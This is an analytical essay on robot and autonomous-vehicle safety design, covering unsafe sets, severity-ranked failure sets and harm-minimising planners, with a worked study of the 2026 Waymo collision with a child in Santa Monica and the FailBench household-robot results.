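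If the designer counts a sudden power loss as a permitted disturbance and falling on somebody as a failure, every state in which the robot stands within a body's length of a person is in *U*. No control software can change this, because the robot cannot control its motion without power. The designer can keep people further away, add a battery that lasts long enough for the robot to sit down, or build joints that lock or sink slowly without power. The battery also makes the controlled version of the emergency stop usable, since the robot can sit down before the power goes off. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization was drafting a separate safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance actively.

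## Severity, and what to do when failure cannot be avoided

The failure set *F* treats all unacceptable outcomes alike. It includes both a car touching a pedestrian at walking pace and a car hitting one at 40 mph, without ranking the gentler collision as better.

### The argument for a hard boundary

The case for a yes-or-no failure set has three premises:

1. Some outcomes are unacceptable.
2. A designer may not accept an unacceptable outcome in return for something else, such as a shorter journey.
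3. Only a constraint rules out every such exchange, because a large enough gain elsewhere can offset any finite penalty.

The designer must therefore put the unacceptable outcomes into a set that the robot may not enter.

One objection to Premise 1 is that harms differ in degree. Wherever the designer draws the line, two nearly identical outcomes will be on opposite sides of it, as with the force limits for collaborative robots. The exact position of the line is therefore somewhat arbitrary, but the same is true of speed limits, and few people think they should be abolished for that reason.

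Premise 2 covers exchanging an unacceptable outcome for an acceptable gain, but not choosing between two unacceptable outcomes, which robots sometimes have to do. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, inserts an object into a car's path and counts a collision as unavoidable if no constant braking of up to 8 m/s² along that path would prevent it. When the software had half a second to react, 22% of the cases in one test set and 28% in the other were unavoidable. The criterion ignores swerving, so the car might have avoided some of these collisions by steering.

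Premise 3 is false as stated, because a strict priority also rules out every trade of safety for performance. Suppose a robot first minimises harm and considers journey time only to choose between equally harmless policies. No time saved can then offset any harm. Where the robot can avoid harm altogether, the priority and the constraint permit exactly the same policies. They differ only inside the unsafe set *U*. There, no policy is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint, so a safety filter has no permitted action to choose, but a robot following the priority can still choose the least harmful option. The argument for a hard boundary is therefore a sound reason never to trade safety for performance, but not a reason to treat all failures as equal.

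### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 am, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reconstructs the event from video. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and a large SUV. The Waymo car braked from 17 mph but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) says police did not report any injuries, but the NTSB recorded minor ones.

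Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both braked at 8 m/s², that gap corresponds to the human braking about a quarter of a second later. The difference matters to the child because an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

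NHTSA opened an inquiry (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026) into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The inquiry also covers whether the car kept to speed limits and how it behaved after the impact. The agency then asked Waymo how its cars recognise school zones and groups of children, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. The NTSB's preliminary findings, released on 3 March, leave the probable cause open.

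The crash happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* suggests that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but the published figures don't establish it. A car accelerating at 2 m/s² goes from 15 to 17 mph in just over 3 metres, so the Waymo could have stayed within the lower limit until the zone ended.

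The car failed if *F* contains any contact with a pedestrian, but not if *F* contains only injuries that need hospital treatment. Under the first definition, hitting the pedestrian at 6, 14 or 17 mph is equally a failure. Waymo's comparison with a human driver concerns severity, which neither definition measures. NHTSA's question about caution is closer to *U*, because NHTSA is asking whether the car should have been driving in a way that left it unable to stop for a child.

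### Whether a slower car would have stopped

A car that brakes at a constant rate loses the same amount of *squared* speed over each metre. The Waymo car slowed from 17 to 6 mph, so its squared speed fell by 17² − 6² = 253, and √253 is about 15.9. With the same braking over the same distance, a car that started at 15.9 mph or less would have stopped before reaching the girl. At 15 mph, the limit that applied 12 metres earlier, it would have stopped with about a tenth of the braking distance to spare. The real margin would probably have been larger, since a slower car also travels less far before its brakes respond. The girl had come from the car's left and was already in front of its right headlight, so the car might have missed her by arriving a moment later, even without a full stop.

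This calculation covers one child who appeared at one distance. The definition of *U* requires a policy that works for every permitted disturbance, including children who appear later. The next table gives the speed at which a car would hit a child who steps into its path and stays there, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s².

| Distance when the child steps out | Car at 10 mph | Car at 15 mph | Car at 17 mph | Car at 25 mph |
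|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m | Stops | Stops | 6 mph | 23 mph |
| 5 m | Stops | 10 mph | 14 mph | 25 mph |
| 3 m | 6 mph | 15 mph | 17 mph | 25 mph |

At 17 mph, the row for 7 metres roughly matches Waymo's account, though the actual distance and delay are not public. Driving at 15 mph would have avoided this collision, but the car would still have been in *U* if the designer allows for a child stepping out 5 metres ahead. If the designer allows for 3 metres, even 10 mph is too fast. If the designer assumes that no child will run out from a queue of stopped cars, the car was outside *U* until she appeared, and the guarantee did not cover what happened next. That assumption seems hard to defend beside a school at drop-off time.

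The table also shows how severe each collision is, which a yes-or-no analysis leaves out. Every car in the bottom row fails, but the impact at 10 mph has about a sixth of the energy of the one at 25 mph, so slowing down is worthwhile even where it cannot prevent the collision.

Waymo's 14 mph figure doesn't account for the choice of approach speed if it comes from the kind of model the company has described before. *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, used a simulated driver called NIEON, who is unimpaired and always has eyes on the conflict. The simulation gives NIEON the same approach as the automated car until the conflict begins, so in Santa Monica it too would have arrived at 17 mph. The comparison leaves out a parent who would have driven past the school at 10 mph. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor, ReD, which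 can also represent a competent driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. Such a driver would be a better benchmark for NHTSA's question.

### Being at rest when a collision happens

Passive motion safety, which Fraichard proposed, requires only that the robot be at rest if a collision happens. The Waymo car did not meet this standard because it was still moving at up to 6 mph.

The weaker guarantee allows some bad behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot rolls onto a cycle path and stops 2 metres in front of a cyclist travelling at 5 m/s. A cyclist who brakes at 3 m/s² needs more than 4 metres to stop, so they collide, but the guarantee still holds because the robot is at rest. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) describes a stronger condition, *passive friendly safety*, under which a robot that stops must also leave moving obstacles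 enough time and space to avoid it. The designer then has to assume how hard other people can brake, and if the model lets obstacles stop instantly, the stronger condition adds nothing.

Both conditions are still yes-or-no, so they provide no basis for a robot that cannot stop in time to choose a 3 mph collision over a 30 mph one.

### Ranked failure sets

A designer can keep sharp boundaries and use several of them to separate levels of severity. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) divides loss states into classes from least to most severe. It also separates reversible losses, such as frightening a pedestrian or breaking a minor traffic rule, from irreversible ones, such as injury or property damage, and calls for an evasive manoeuvre when an irreversible loss threatens.

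To use such classes with reachability, let *F*₁ contain every failure, *F*₂ every failure of at least moderate severity, and *F*₃ only the worst. Each set lies inside the one before, so their unsafe sets are nested in the same way. For the car and the wall, at 20 m/s with braking at 8 m/s², they are:

| Failure set | What counts as failure | Unsafe if the wall is nearer than |
|---|---|---|
| *F*₁ | Any contact | 25 m |
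| *F*₂ | Contact above 5 m/s | 23.4 m |
| *F*₃ | Contact above 10 m/s | 18.75 m |

The robot stays out of *U*₁ while it can. If it is already in *U*₁, it stays out of *U*₂, and so on. At 24 metres the car cannot avoid touching the wall, but it can still keep the impact below 5 m/s. Three classes need three value functions, which triples the computation but does not make it grow exponentially. The FAA's table of failure conditions is similar in that each severity class has its own limit on probability.

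Mballo, Lee and Tomlin (2025), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems*, worked out a two-level version in detail. The system may never break a hard constraint, but it may break a soft one for up to a chosen total time *Q*, which an extra state variable tracks. For example, a helicopter pilot making a forced landing may need to exceed the engine's torque limit briefly. If the two constraints conflict, the ordinary method may find no safe starting state, while allowing soft violations for up to *Q* makes some available. They prove that with *Q* = 0 the result is the classical one. The time limit holds against worst-case disturbances, so the designer knows in advance how long the violation can last. It limits only the duration, so a second slightly over the torque limit counts the same as a second far over it.

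Arab and colleagues tested emergency steering in 1,880 simulations of a T-junction that varied speed, time to collision and road grip. The steering strategies avoided a collision in 81% of cases, and the mean impact speed was 9.0 km/h, compared with 18.9 km/h for emergency braking alone. A separate mode for limiting damage applied in only 1.9% of the feasible conditions, because stopping and steering clear were about equally difficult at this junction. That share could be very different for other road layouts.

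Ranking failures by severity requires agreement on the order. Most people would consider a dented van less severe than a broken leg, but it is harder to compare a broken leg with a small chance of death. The ranking still gives the robot no way to choose between failures in the same class.

### Minimising harm inside the unsafe set

With enough classes, ranking becomes a continuous measure. Let *h*(*x*) be the harm in state *x*, which is zero outside *F* and positive inside it. The least harm the robot can guarantee, ignoring disturbances, satisfies an equation much like the safety Bellman equation:

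*W*(*x*) = max{ *h*(*x*), min over actions *u* of *W*(*f*(*x*, *u*)) }

*W* is zero outside *U* and positive inside it, so it marks the boundary of *U* and also ranks the states inside by severity. For the wall, with impact speed as the harm, *W* = √(*v*² − 2*as*) inside *U*. At 20 m/s, a car 1 metre from the wall can reduce its impact speed only to 19.6 m/s, while a car 24 metres away can reduce it to 4 m/s.

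The ordinary value function *V* also ranks states inside *U*, but by the depth of overlap with the obstacle. For the wall this gives the same order as *W*, since *W* = √(−2*aV*). When the obstacles differ, the ranking can be badly wrong. If a car must either run squarely into a cardboard box or clip a cyclist by 20 centimetres, the signed distance ranks clipping the cyclist as the better outcome because the overlap is smaller.

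The harm function must therefore represent what the robot hits and how. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) combines the probability of a collision with its severity, using a kinetic-energy model that gives different values to different collision configurations. The method is fast enough for a car to use while planning its motion. It averages over uncertain outcomes, so unlike *W* it gives no guarantee about the worst one.

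### Failing Gracefully

*Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to household robots that may break down at any moment. It uses "failure" for a fault in the robot, such as a dead motor or a slipping gripper, and "interaction" for the resulting harm. A robot carrying hot water past somebody can't predict when its gripper will slip, but it can hold the bottle farther from them.

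Their planner considers three parts of the robot that could do damage: its body, the object it carries and that object's contents. At each step it assumes that a fault happens now and estimates the probability *P* that each part harms each nearby person or thing. It multiplies *P* by a severity *S*, adds up the products, and chooses the path that minimises

the sum over all steps of [ motion cost + *w* × (sum of *P* × *S*) ],

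where the weight *w* sets how much the impact counts against efficiency. The chance that a fault occurs is not in the formula.

To test the estimates, Nguyen and colleagues built FailBench, a physics simulation that can inject faults into a robot's motors, sensors, gripper and power supply. In the experiment, a robot arm carried an object over a table, and the only fault was dropping it. Fragile or dangerous items had a severity of 10 and ordinary ones 2. The program estimated *P* from how much the carried object's outline overlapped that of each item below. The researchers compared four paths with *w* = 1, and simulated each path 60 times with a 25% chance of a drop.

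| Path | Motion cost | Predicted impact | Total cost | Impact observed in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The observed figures seem to be on a different scale from the predictions, so only their order can be compared. The predictions were right about which path was safest and which was most harmful. Path 1 was predicted to be slightly safer than path 3, but it did about eight times as much harm as path 3. With roughly 15 drops per path, a few unlucky hits could explain part of that difference.

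Nguyen and colleagues describe path 2 as the best balance because it has the lowest total cost. Its cost is only 0.012 lower than path 3's, a difference of less than 1% of the total, but it did 14 times as much harm as path 3 in simulation. The result also depends on the weight *w*, and the method doesn't determine which weight is right. The planner would choose path 3 with *w* above about 1.2, and path 4 with *w* above about 4.7.

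### Whether grading harm gives the boundary away

Path 2 illustrates the main worry about graded harm. Once severity is added to motion cost, a designer can accept more harm in exchange for efficiency, which premise 2 forbids. The usual reply is that harms are ranked only after avoidance has become impossible. This is correct if reducing harm has strict priority over performance. From any state outside *U* the robot can achieve *W* = 0, so a robot that minimises *W* first and considers performance second never enters *U* voluntarily. The weight *w* weakens the boundary because it lets performance offset harm.

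The robot has only an estimate of *U*, and a conservative estimate can make it give up on avoiding failure too early. Suppose a car can brake at 8 m/s², but its software assumes 4. It is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry 40 metres ahead. The software calculates that a collision at about 9 m/s is unavoidable and steers into a roadside barrier to limit the damage, although the car could have stopped in 25 metres. The designer can use a conservative estimate to decide when the filter must intervene. A second, optimistic estimate can then determine when the car may accept a lesser harm instead of trying to avoid all harm.

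The problem is harder when *U* covers ordinary operation. If the designer allows for a gripper that may slip at any moment, every state in which an arm holds a cup above a laptop is unsafe. If the designer assumes that children may run out from behind any parked car, most city driving is unsafe too. The ranking then applies nearly all the time. Under a strict priority, the robot would accept any detour for even a slight reduction in harm, so it might hardly work at all. Nguyen and colleagues similarly reject no-go zones because they shrink the space in which the robot can operate. Some trade-off between minor harm and usefulness is hard to avoid.

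Ranked sets can limit that trade. The designer finds the largest failure set whose unsafe set still leaves the robot room to work, and uses it as the hard boundary. A domestic arm might never carry boiling water above a person, however long the detour, while a weighted sum governs how close it passes to the dishes. This extends Fraichard's principle of guaranteeing less when a full guarantee is impossible. It also shows regulators and customers which harms the designer has decided to trade, so they can object.

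Severity measures can also distort judgement after a collision. Waymo presented the lower impact speed in Santa Monica as evidence of a "material safety benefit", and it may well be right about the braking. But a company judged only on how hard its cars hit people could improve its record by braking sooner and harder, while still driving past schools at the same speed.
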